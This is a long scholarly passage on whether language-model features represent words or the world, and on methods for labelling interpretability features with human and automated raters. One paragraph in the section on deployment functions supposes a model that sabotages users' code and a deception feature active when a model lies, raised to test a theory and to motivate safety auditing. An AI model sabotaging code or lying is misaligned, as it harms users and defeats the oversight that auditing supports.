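The best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. Bender and Koller conclude that even if the octopus replies sensibly to a message about coconuts, it does not know what the message means, because it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with the fruit.

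In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the lists of numbers inside a language model can represent things in the world. They call the connection between a representation and what it represents referential grounding. They argue that a state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and that evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

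Goldstein and Levinstein think that text can satisfy the first condition, because people write about the world they live in, and so the world affects what they write. We rely on similar causal chains when we learn about quarks or ancient cities from books and diagrams. They add that a representation need not be an effect of what it represents. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, but neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

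Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models differ substantially from animals in depending entirely on other people's reports. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the further difficulty that words often occur without the things they refer to. People write about coconuts that are absent or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Text is a much better source of information about lasting facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms. The indirect chain is therefore more convincing for a state that links Paris to France than for one that merely becomes active when Paris is mentioned.

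Goldstein and Levinstein think that models which process images and text together gain a form of sensory grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, because a model that receives pixels might represent only patterns of pixels. They also deny that a body is enough. If engineers attach a language model to a robot to translate instructions into commands, another part of the machine does the moving, and the history of the language model's own states stays the same. Newer robotics models such as Google's Gemini Robotics are different, because their training combines images, language, and records of the robot's posture and movements. Some of their states may persist because they helped the robot act successfully.

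On this view, to show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents the bridge, we need to know why training produced the feature, not only that it responds to photographs of the bridge.

### What training does to a feature

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage known as pretraining. At each step, the training algorithm calculates how a tiny change to each weight, w, would affect the prediction error, L. It then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

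w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 after the words "The capital of France is", and a weight v determines how strongly the feature raises the model's score for "Paris". The model currently gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6. If the next token in the training text is "Paris", the rate of change is (0.6 − 1) × 2 = −0.8, so with η at 0.1 the weight rises by 0.08. If the text continues with "beautiful" instead, the rate is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the weight falls by 0.12. When "Paris" follows six times out of ten, these changes cancel, since 6 × 0.08 = 4 × 0.12. The algorithm also adjusts the earlier weights that produce the feature, so that the feature becomes more active in contexts where a higher activation would have reduced the error.

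Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a kind of selection. Weights that reduce the error tend to stay, much as traits that help an animal survive tend to spread. The main difference, they say, is that mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in a direction that reduces the error. They consider this difference irrelevant because both processes provide a standard for when a part is working normally.

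Natural selection also differs from training in that it works on a population whose members survive and reproduce at different rates. Training usually adjusts a single network, whose features do not reproduce. If functions require reproduction, gradient training cannot provide them. But that requirement would also rule out functions that an individual animal acquires by learning, which many philosophers accept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that Shea allows even Swampman's states to acquire content once Swampman has learned from successes and failures. A network that improves through feedback has at least as good a claim to having states with content.

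A sceptic could reply that an animal learns from what happens to it after it acts, such as finding food or burning its paw, whereas in pretraining an algorithm only compares the model's predictions with text and adjusts its weights. If learning confers functions because past success explains why a disposition exists, then pretraining confers them too. If the outcome must also be good for the learner, this is much less clear.

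Even if training gives features functions, it may not give one to every feature researchers find. A heart makes a thumping sound because it pumps blood, but making the sound is not its function. Similarly, a direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could be a by-product of something else that reduced the error. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that training selected the state because of the information it carried, which is a claim about the state's history. Researchers could look for evidence of this by checking copies of the model saved during training to see whether the feature grew as it began to improve predictions.

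### Words, beliefs or facts

Even if we accept that training confers functions, we still have to decide whether a feature's function is to track the world or only to track text. In the calculation above, the change in the weight depended only on which token came next, so a false sentence changes the weight in exactly the same way as a true one.

This supports the position of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper argues that a pretrained model's features represent statistics about which words appear together, and that further training redirects the features towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's answers. It adds that a system could still understand things about the world without states that represent the world directly.

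The argument about co-occurrence is easiest to follow for Word2Vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. It gives each word a list of numbers by learning to predict which words occur near each other. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk announcement that shares its title with a paper by the philosopher Fintan Mallory, takes this algorithm as the starting point for applying teleosemantics to language models. In Word2Vec, one table of weights supplies the numbers for "Paris", and a second table uses them to score possible neighbours. This helps the algorithm when "Paris" does occur near words such as "France". On Millikan's theory, the numbers would therefore represent facts about which words occur near "Paris" rather than facts about the city.

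Shea's rule for choosing between correlations leads to a similar answer for pretraining. A correlation with word patterns directly explains why the model predicts text well, while a correlation with the city explains it only if we add that text tends to reflect the facts.

But a network whose task is to predict text may still represent the world in order to do so. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and then change its answer to a wrong one. Both cases are possible, but neither shows that real models work this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text may sometimes be enough for referential grounding, most plausibly in rule-bound domains such as board games.

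They are more confident about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In one common method, human reviewers compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Its scores serve as the reward for training the language model. If reviewers prefer accurate answers, states that help produce true answers are more likely to persist, and success depends on how the world is. Williams agrees that this kind of training can give a model the task of answering truthfully, since it discourages false answers for being false.

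However, reviewers can reward only what they believe to be true. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard about it. "Warsaw" would still be the right prediction of what people write, but the wrong answer to the question of what Poland's capital is. We can extend the case to fine-tuning, where reviewers who have not heard the news will reward "Warsaw". According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the feature that produced this answer correctly represents what people believe. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, it is natural to say that the feature misrepresents the capital.

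This is the same problem as whether the frog's cell represents the fly or the image on its retina. Human beliefs are the nearer cause of the reward, and the facts are the more distant. For the frog, we can point out that only a real insect would have fed its ancestors, but no such benefit depends on whether the reviewers are right. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolved to do things such as feed and flee, and Cojocariu argues that it loses force when training selects for linguistic adequacy.

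That objection is weaker when human opinion doesn't decide the reward. Developers also train models to write programs that must pass automatic tests, and a program that fails gets no reward even if every reviewer expected it to work. The case for representing something beyond human beliefs may therefore be stronger for a feature that tracks errors in code than for one that tracks capital cities. The answer to the words-or-world question may differ between features in the same model.

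### How to test for words or world

Williams reframes the question so that experiments could answer it. He starts from structural correspondence, in which the structure of internal states matches the structure of a domain, as a map's does. Researchers have found many such correspondences. In BERT and two similar models, for example, terms for similar colours produce similar activations, so the activations form a rough map of colour space.

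The structure of word use resembles the structure of the world. For example, people use "turquoise" in much the same contexts as other words for blue-green colours. A model could therefore rely on the pattern of word use alone, and its activations would still mirror colour space as a side effect. Williams argues that such a correspondence gives a state its content only if later processing is sensitive to the relevant relations between states and the model's success depends on how good the correspondence is.

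Jack Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence for the sensitivity requirement. They studied how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the model adds a particular list of numbers to its activations, which changes its likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the model was processing other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases. Still, the result suggests that the model uses a fairly general relation between countries and capitals.

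That relation could be between countries and their real capitals, or between the names of countries and the city names that most often accompany them. Usually these match, but Williams suggests that "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". He proposes the following experiment:

1. Choose a layer in which the model seems to use the relation.
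2. Adjust the activations so that they match the real capitals more closely, and measure how much the model's performance improves.
3. Start again, but adjust the activations to match the word statistics more closely.
4. Compare the results. The adjustment that helps more indicates which structure the model is using.

Performance has to be defined differently for different models. A pretrained model does well if it gives high probabilities to what people would write, whereas a fine-tuned assistant does well if its answers are true.

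In the nearest existing study, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations. Pushing the activations away from the correct coordinates made the model much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them towards the correct coordinates helped only a little. Williams points out that both models had only been pretrained, yet the researchers scored their answers against the real map. They also did not run the same test with word statistics. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the models use something like geography, but does not rule out that they use patterns of words.

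Agreement between models cannot settle what their internal states represent either. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models improve, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, because they are all approaching an accurate picture of the same reality. Landau and Keren reply that even if two models organise their inputs in similar ways, that doesn't show what any of their states represents. They also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models produce more chance correlations. Correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement, though the models still shared some local structure.

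### Letting the use decide

The proposals so far rely on "etiological" functions, which come from a feature's history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, another abstract for the 2026 conference, instead bases functions on what people use the system for. ("Metasemantics" is the study of what gives states their content.) A system's deployment functions are the things people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text.

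Parts of the system get their functions from the whole. If a part helps the system do its job by carrying information about Paris, then carrying that information is the part's function, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so. The abstract uses the example of Roman concrete to answer the objection that engineers cannot intend anything for parts they do not know about. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contributed to that purpose by forming the plates.

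The proposal suits interpretability researchers, who usually want to know why a model succeeds or fails at the tasks people now give it, which may differ from what its training favoured. The proposal also avoids the Swampman problem. If a computer randomly generated an exact copy of a model's weights, the copy's features would have content as soon as someone used it.

Whether a model's output is an error can depend on what the model is used for. Suppose a travel company uses a model to answer questions about geography, and a phone manufacturer uses the same weights to suggest the next word as people type. Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, and few people notice. In both products, a feature that links Poland to Warsaw leads the model to produce "Warsaw". This is an error for the travel company but a good suggestion for the phone manufacturer, because most people would still type "Warsaw".

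If the feature's job in the travel assistant is to carry information about the capital, it now misrepresents the capital. In the phone, its job is to carry information about what people write, so it is still correct. The feature has different content in the two products even though their networks are identical. A theory based on training gives it the same content in both, because its history is the same.

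This result makes sense if we want to explain why one product failed and the other did not. It is less convenient for anyone who publishes a list of labelled features, since each label would apply only to a particular use. It is also hard to apply to a general assistant. A user might ask for the capital of Poland and then for a story in which the capital is somewhere else, and it is unclear whether the feature's content should change halfway through the conversation.

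Deployment functions alone also cannot determine whether a feature represents words or the world. The travel assistant could give true answers by relying entirely on which words go together, and its features would then contribute to the task by tracking words. We would still need an experiment like the one Williams proposes to find out how a feature helps.

The theory also has trouble with features that do not help with the intended task at all. If a feature's only effect is to make a model sabotage users' code, it seems to have no deployment function, and hence no content, because nobody deployed the model to do this. Yet a safety auditor would want to label such a feature. A defender could reply that most worrying features also have legitimate uses. For example, a feature for deception may help the model recognise fraud, and it could keep that content when the model lies. This reply would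 not cover a feature with no legitimate use.

### Replacing the theories

The third option is to treat neural networks as a new kind of thing and develop a theory of content specifically for them. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* presents a dilemma for this option. If the new theory still relies on information and selection, it is a revised version of the old ones, which is the second option. If it relies on something fundamentally different, it is unclear why researchers should use methods from cognitive science, such as removing a part to see what goes wrong.

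The first half of the dilemma does not affect someone choosing a label, because it makes no difference whether we call a good theory new or revised. The second half is more serious, because probes and interventions are evidence about content only if content has something to do with information and use. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who take the third option seriously, therefore ask any new theory to do the same things as the old ones: distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how errors are possible, identify which internal states represent, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states.

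So far there are more reasons to want a new theory than there are worked-out candidates:

- *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* argues that both the contents of AI systems' states and the facts that determine those contents could be unlike ours, but describes much of its own discussion as exploratory.
- Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the major theories explain how a system's states get their content only by assuming that the system already represents things. Wu does not offer a replacement.
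- Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, borrows from the philosophy of science, which studies how scientific models represent their targets. He concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed, and does not directly represent the world. This is a claim about the whole model, so it offers little help with a single feature.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise a problem about AI systems that combine a language model with memory, search and other tools, as many now do. The state that represents something in such a system might belong to the language model, to another component, or to a loop that runs through several components. A researcher who examines only the language model's features could miss it.

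### Labelling a Paris feature

Suppose researchers find a feature that activates on "Paris", "the French capital" and "the city where the Louvre is", but not on "Paris Hilton" or "Paris, Texas". Increasing its activation makes the model write about the Eiffel Tower. Even without a theory of content, these results count against the label "the word 'Paris'", because the feature activates on phrases that lack the word and doesn't activate on some that contain it.

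The theories differ on whether the feature represents Paris or contexts in which "Paris" occurs. None of the works above discusses this feature, but their arguments suggest the following labels.

| Position | In a pretrained model | In a fine-tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Paris | Paris |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Unsettled, since predicting text may not be enough | Paris, if accurate answers were what training rewarded |
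| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Contexts in which "Paris" occurs | Paris as people believe it to be |
| Williams | Unsettled until an experiment compares the two structures | Also unsettled, but with more reason to expect "Paris" |
| Deployment functions | Depends on the use, for example contexts in which "Paris" occurs in a phone keyboard | Depends on the use, for example Paris in a travel assistant |

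The labels "Paris" and "contexts in which 'Paris' occurs" predict almost the same activations, so testing more sentences is unlikely to decide between them. The main difference is what would count as a mistake under each label. If people often wrote that the Louvre was in Lyon, a model might learn not to activate the feature when someone mentioned the museum. That would be an error if the feature represents Paris, but not if it represents the contexts in which people use the word.

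Someone who only wants to find conversations about Paris can use the shorter label without deciding whether the feature represents the city or patterns in text. The distinction matters more to someone investigating why a model gave a false answer. If the feature represents the city, the model may have got the city wrong, but if it represents patterns in text, the feature may have worked correctly and reproduced a mistake that people often make.

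## Drafting a description from the inputs that activate a feature

Researchers usually draft a first description of a feature by collecting inputs that activate it and working out what those inputs have in common. Once they notice that a feature has to do with Paris, for example, they can ask whether it represents Paris or contexts in which "Paris" occurs.

### Labelling by hand

The procedure has four steps. One of the clearest examples is a feature that Bricken and colleagues found in a small language model.

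1. Collect inputs across the activation range. Researchers run a large body of text through the network, record the feature's activation on every token, and sample passages with strong, middling and weak activations.
2. Look for what the passages share. It may be the token itself, the topic, the language, or whatever tends to come next. In this case, the tokens with strong activations were almost all in Arabic script.
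3. Write a description that someone else could apply to new text. "Arabic script" is better than "Arabic", because the feature also fires on Farsi and Urdu.
4. Look for exceptions, meaning inputs that fit the description but leave the feature inactive, and inputs that activate it without fitting.

The last step is the hardest because exceptions can have several explanations. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. In several passages, however, the feature is inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), where another feature is active instead. The label is roughly right, but the dictionary splits Arabic script across several features.

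In other cases, the exceptions show that the description is too crude. Bricken and colleagues also compared a feature for DNA sequences with a simple rule that matched strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When the two disagreed, the feature was usually right. For example, it fired on the punctuation just before a sequence, where the model has to predict that DNA comes next.

Researchers must also decide which activations to treat as mistakes. The label "Arabic script" is adequate if the weak activations on other scripts are errors or noise, but it should be a longer list if they are part of what the feature represents. This is the disjunction problem again, and examples alone do not solve it. Bricken and colleagues prioritized strong activations because they change the model's predictions more. They could make a strong case for this in their one-layer model, but said that the argument for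 larger models was not conclusive.

### One rater and a 14-point scale

Arabic script and DNA are unusually easy to recognise. To test how well descriptions fit more typical features, Bricken and colleagues had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, blindly score a random selection of SAE features and ordinary neurons. The team divided each activation range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn formed one interpretation from the whole range, then scored intervals separately against it.

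The 14-point scale gave up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the feature made more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron got 0, which meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median interval from an SAE feature got 12. Strongly activating intervals fitted the interpretations better than weakly activating ones.

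The gap is too large to come from small differences in judgement, but one person gave all the scores, so we can't tell from them whether a second rater would have written the same descriptions. The scale also directly rewards confident and specific interpretations, even though these can be wrong. Bricken and colleagues said they trusted no available metric more than human judgement, and they turned to automation because the manual work was so slow.

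### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give a plain account of how the method begins. The whole procedure has three stages:

1. Explain. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
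2. Simulate. A model that has the explanation but not the real activations predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The score depends on whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the correlation is

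r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

In an invented example, a neuron fires on words for bridges, and the two candidate explanations are "transport" and "bridges". The test passage is "Ferries pass under bridges".

| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "transport" | Simulated from "bridges" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferries | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| under | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bridges | 8 | 8 | 4 |

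The real activations average 2, so their differences from the average are −2, −2, −2 and 6. The simulation from "transport" averages 4, and its differences are 4, −4, −4 and 4. The products of these pairs add up to −8 + 8 + 8 + 24 = 32. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 64 for the simulation, so the score is 32/√(48 × 64), or about 0.58.

For "bridges", the same calculation gives 24/√(48 × 12), which is 1. The explanation gets a perfect score even though the simulated activation on "bridges" is only half the real one, because correlation ignores scale.

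If the passage is instead "They pass under bridges", with no ferries, "transport" also scores 1. An explanation that is too broad scores lower only if the test passages contain things it wrongly covers. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that Bills and colleagues used a mix of random passages and those with the highest activations. A rare feature is inactive on most random text, so this mainly tests whether the simulator can distinguish large activations from zero. Bills and colleagues themselves noticed that explanations were often "overly broad", and credited their teammate Leo Gao with spotting this first.

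OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, but its researchers said that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. More capable models wrote better ones. Scores also improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

A high score did not guarantee an accurate explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats each explanation as a claim that a neuron activates on all and only the text that refers to some concept. By this strict standard, even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates.

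A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that the neuron had no simple pattern to find. Bricken and colleagues' results suggest that the second reason was common. They ran a similar procedure with Anthropic's Claude 2, which explained and predicted SAE features much better than it did neurons.

### Labelling a whole dictionary

SAEs made automation more necessary, since a dictionary can have millions of entries. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues adapted the approach to this scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. Later studies have borrowed their way of sampling examples and their scoring methods, which mostly replace token-by-token simulation with simpler classification tasks.

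Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrate current practice in *DECODE*, which uses 16,384 SAE features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they collected 20 passages, five from each quarter of the activation range, and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description. They took two more descriptions, written by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

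Kim and colleagues measured agreement among the three models' descriptions of each feature. Their program splits the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each description has a total weight of 1, split equally among its phrases. A group's weight counts in full if its phrases come from all three models, by half if they come from two, and not at all if they come from one. For example, if two models write "mathematics" and the third writes "school", the mathematics group scores ½ × 2 = 1 and the school group scores 0, so agreement is 1 out of a possible 3, or 0.33.

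Agreement is useful for deciding which features to check, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models can miss the same things. They therefore asked three interpretability researchers to inspect some of the features, then trained a classifier on each expert's judgements to sort the rest. In the final totals, 45 to 51% of the features were classed as "well explained", and 43 to 46% were classed as having activating passages with no coherent pattern. These figures are rough because the classifiers' labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29 out of 1 against a reference set that one author prepared with help from a language model. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65.

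The experts' sessions reveal more about how labelling goes wrong. One expert, who tended to read the models' suggestions before the passages, saw the suggestion "missing" for feature 10361, found few matches for that idea and marked the descriptions as inadequate. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the descriptions had been right. The same expert reversed two other labels in a similar way. The two experts who formed their own hypothesis before reading the suggestions did not have this problem, so Kim and colleagues recommend that order.

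An expert found another problem only by comparing the passages that activated two features. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each description fit its own passages, so the expert did not see this arbitrary gap when reading the two sets separately.

Newer methods give the labelling model more chances to correct its descriptions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe agents that test their own explanations and systems that use counterexamples to revise descriptions. They treat every description as a hypothesis, and consider the evidence for it weak if it consists only of selected activating examples.

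### Which examples, and how much of them

In many early studies, researchers looked only at the inputs with the highest activations. These are easy to collect, but Bricken and colleagues warned that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until researchers look at weaker activations. If a neuron fires at 10 for legal documents and at 4 for recipes, its top twenty passages may all come from legal documents.

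For each feature, Claude 2 received up to 49 examples: ten from the top of the feature's activation range, 24 from lower intervals, five chosen at random, and ten in which the tokens that usually activated the feature appeared in different contexts. The last ten matter for features that respond to a common word in a particular setting. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' features activates on "the" in texts about machine learning. If every example contained "the" in such a text, a labeller might reasonably describe the feature as "the word 'the'". Examples of "the" from cookery books and news reports, where the feature does not activate, show that this description is too broad.

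The labeller also needs enough surrounding text. Bricken and colleagues showed only four tokens on either side of the token in question, which is enough to recognise Arabic script but may not be enough to reveal that a passage is about machine learning. Kim and colleagues put descriptions that missed a shared topic or tone in one category, and those that missed a surface pattern, such as a common word ending, in another. Longer passages make topics easier to identify, but they also contain more accidental similarities that could mislead the labeller.

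### One neuron, several meanings

The choice of dataset can change a label completely. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in BERT's final layer, first using questions from Quora. The sentences with the highest activations included "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" and similar questions about other songs. The obvious label was something like "the meaning of songs".

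They then repeated the search on Wikipedia and on a collection of novels, using the same neuron and weights both times. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates, and included one about plans for a football stadium and one about the Battle of Britain. In the novels, the top sentences were about people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences from four datasets. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not how the researchers had chosen its sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Random directions had patterns in 27 of 33 sets, about the same rate as neurons. A readable pattern among the sentences that most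 strongly activate a direction is therefore not evidence that the network uses that direction.

The sentences that most activate a direction can show different patterns in different datasets, partly because of how BERT represents sentences. Sentences from the same dataset have similar activations, and those with similar meanings have even more similar ones. In any dataset, some sentence lies furthest along a given direction, and the next furthest are likely to be close to it, so they will have something in common even if the direction means nothing. In a different dataset, the furthest sentence is in another part of the activation space, so the pattern changes.

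Looking at the whole range of activations helps distinguish a real trend from such a cluster. On the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Bolukbasi and colleagues found steady rises or falls like this in 23 to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, depending on the dataset. The share fell to 7.4% when they required a steady trend in both the novels and one of the two Wikipedia datasets. Many of the trends therefore described how a neuron behaved on one kind of text.

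This study used whole sentences and ordinary neurons, so its figures do not carry over directly to SAE features, which researchers usually label from individual tokens in mixed text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its approach may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that promote a particular next token, which should behave more consistently, and because each set of top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. A mixed dataset is a sensible precaution, but if the top examples all come from legal documents, the labeller still does not know what the neuron does in other text.

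### What the prompt asks for

A labelling model's answer depends on its instructions as well as the examples it is given. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) publish their labelling instructions in full in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to a particular output and how they influenced one another. Researchers usually group these features by hand, which can take one or two hours per graph. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini label the features and then group them, for 3 to 6 cents per small graph.

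GPT-5 mini receives five activating passages for each feature, the text that the original model was processing, and lists of tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The prompt's instructions are to treat the passages as the main evidence, write one to five words followed by a short elaboration, and avoid hedging. Under the prompt's rules, a tight cluster of tokens that the feature clearly promotes, such as one city or state, "outranks a broader category label". GPT-5 mini should also include any name or place that recurs in even a minority of the passages.

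Suppose all five passages are about American cities and two of them mention Texas. "American cities" covers every example, but GPT-5 mini's instructions require it to mention Texas. If the prompt instead asked for the narrowest description that covers all five passages, the label would probably be different. The choice between "Texas" and "American cities" would then depend on the researchers' instructions as much as on the feature.

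The rule is practical because a broad label can hide a step in the model's reasoning. When a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", researchers want to know whether it first works out that the state is Texas, and a group labelled "US states" would hide this. In 97 of 100 such questions, the system produced a group for the intermediate state or country. Patel and colleagues also checked that changing the groups affected the answers. These results are useful, but they don't show that "Texas" describes each feature in the group better than a broader label would, because the labelling prompt already favoured specific labels.

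Some of the other instructions also affect what a label can express. GPT-5 mini must use everyday vocabulary and avoid words such as "morpheme" and "prepositional phrase", even though a linguist might need them to describe a grammatical feature precisely. It must also not hedge, so a reader cannot tell from the wording whether the evidence was clear or mixed. Although the instructions ask for specific labels, the group labels for arithmetic questions were too coarse to capture structure that earlier research had found in the model. Patel and colleagues note that people interpreting a graph use the surrounding features and the question being answered as well as activating passages.

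### Describing monkey neurons in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried a similar procedure on neurons from two parts of the macaque visual system: V1, an early stage that responds to simple features such as edges, and V4, a later stage that responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture. Because a monkey could not view a million photographs, they used "digital twins", artificial networks trained on recordings to predict how each neuron would respond to an image. They kept only neurons whose responses the twins predicted well, which left 438 in V1 and 205 in V4, or 84% and 52% of those recorded.

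The procedure ran as follows:

1. The twins predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection.
2. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each of the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted responses.
3. From these captions, Gemini wrote a description of what the neuron responded to and what could vary without affecting it. For neurons with enough baseline activity, it wrote another description from the 15 photographs with the weakest responses.
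4. Gemini turned each description into 15 prompts for an image generator. The researchers rotated, shifted and resized the new images to find the most effective version, and the twin predicted the neuron's response.

For 96.1% of the neurons in each area, the best generated image produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of the photographs did. Random photographs given the same adjustments did so for 8.8% of neurons in V4 and 8.1% in V1. Descriptions of what suppressed a neuron also worked well in V4, where the predicted response fell below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of the neurons tested, compared with 13.3% for random photographs. They worked less well in V1, where the figures were 56.6% and 23.5%.

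The prompt for these descriptions asks for concrete visual terms, such as "a thin curved metallic edge" rather than "a tool", which is the opposite of what the prompt for attribution graphs asks for. Given photographs that activated the frog's cell, this prompt would favour "small dark thing", while Patel and colleagues' rules would favour "fly". Philosophers have argued for decades about how to choose between such descriptions, but a line in a prompt can determine the choice before the labelling model has seen any evidence.

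Neuroscientists already know a good deal about what V1 neurons respond to, so the descriptions can be checked against existing knowledge, which is rarely possible for SAE features. The descriptions included the expected edges, orientations and levels of detail, although the researchers had not told Gemini to look for them. Gemini's training data presumably included accounts of V1, so this is not quite an independent rediscovery, but it is still encouraging that the captions led to the right answers.

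The study gives less support to the idea that brains and language models represent things in the same way. The researchers tested the generated images on the twins, not on the monkeys, so strictly speaking they described units of an artificial network that imitate a monkey's neurons. The twins had matched real responses reasonably well on other images, and similar models have passed tests on live animals, so we can probably learn something about the neurons from the results too. But all the photographs came from ImageNet, whose images also helped to train the V4 twin. Given what happened with BERT's neuron 221, it would be worth repeating the work with drawings or scientific images, as Lad and colleagues suggest.

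The method for finding which inputs drive a unit carries over from networks to brains. It is a faster, more verbal version of receptive-field mapping and relies on the same information criterion. A description such as "glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight" may predict a V4 neuron's response very well, but to learn whether the monkey uses that neuron to recognise eyes, researchers would have to study what the rest of the brain does with its signal.

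## Testing a description against new inputs

A labelling model writes a description to fit the passages it was given, so a good fit on those passages is weak evidence that the description is accurate. Researchers therefore test descriptions on new passages to see whether they are too broad, covering inputs on which the feature stays inactive, or too narrow, leaving out inputs on which it fires.

### Detection and fuzzing

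Simulation scoring takes a lot of compute because it predicts a feature's activation at every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all. They concluded that a good description should work as a classifier, separating the passages on which the feature fires from the rest.

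Their detection test works as follows:

1. A program collects passages on which the feature fires, at various strengths, and mixes in passages on which it does not.
2. A language model, the scorer, reads the description and the passages but not the activations.
3. For each passage, the scorer answers whether the feature fires anywhere in it.
4. The program compares the answers with the real activations.

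Fuzzing applies the same kind of test to individual tokens. The program marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description. The marked tokens activate the feature in only some of the passages.

Using both tests helps to locate the error in a description. For the feature that fires on "the" in texts about machine learning, the description "the word 'the'" would do well on fuzzing because it picks out the right tokens, but it would fail detection because nearly every English passage contains "the". The description "texts about machine learning" would pass detection but do poorly on fuzzing, because the scorer couldn't tell from it which tokens the feature fires on.

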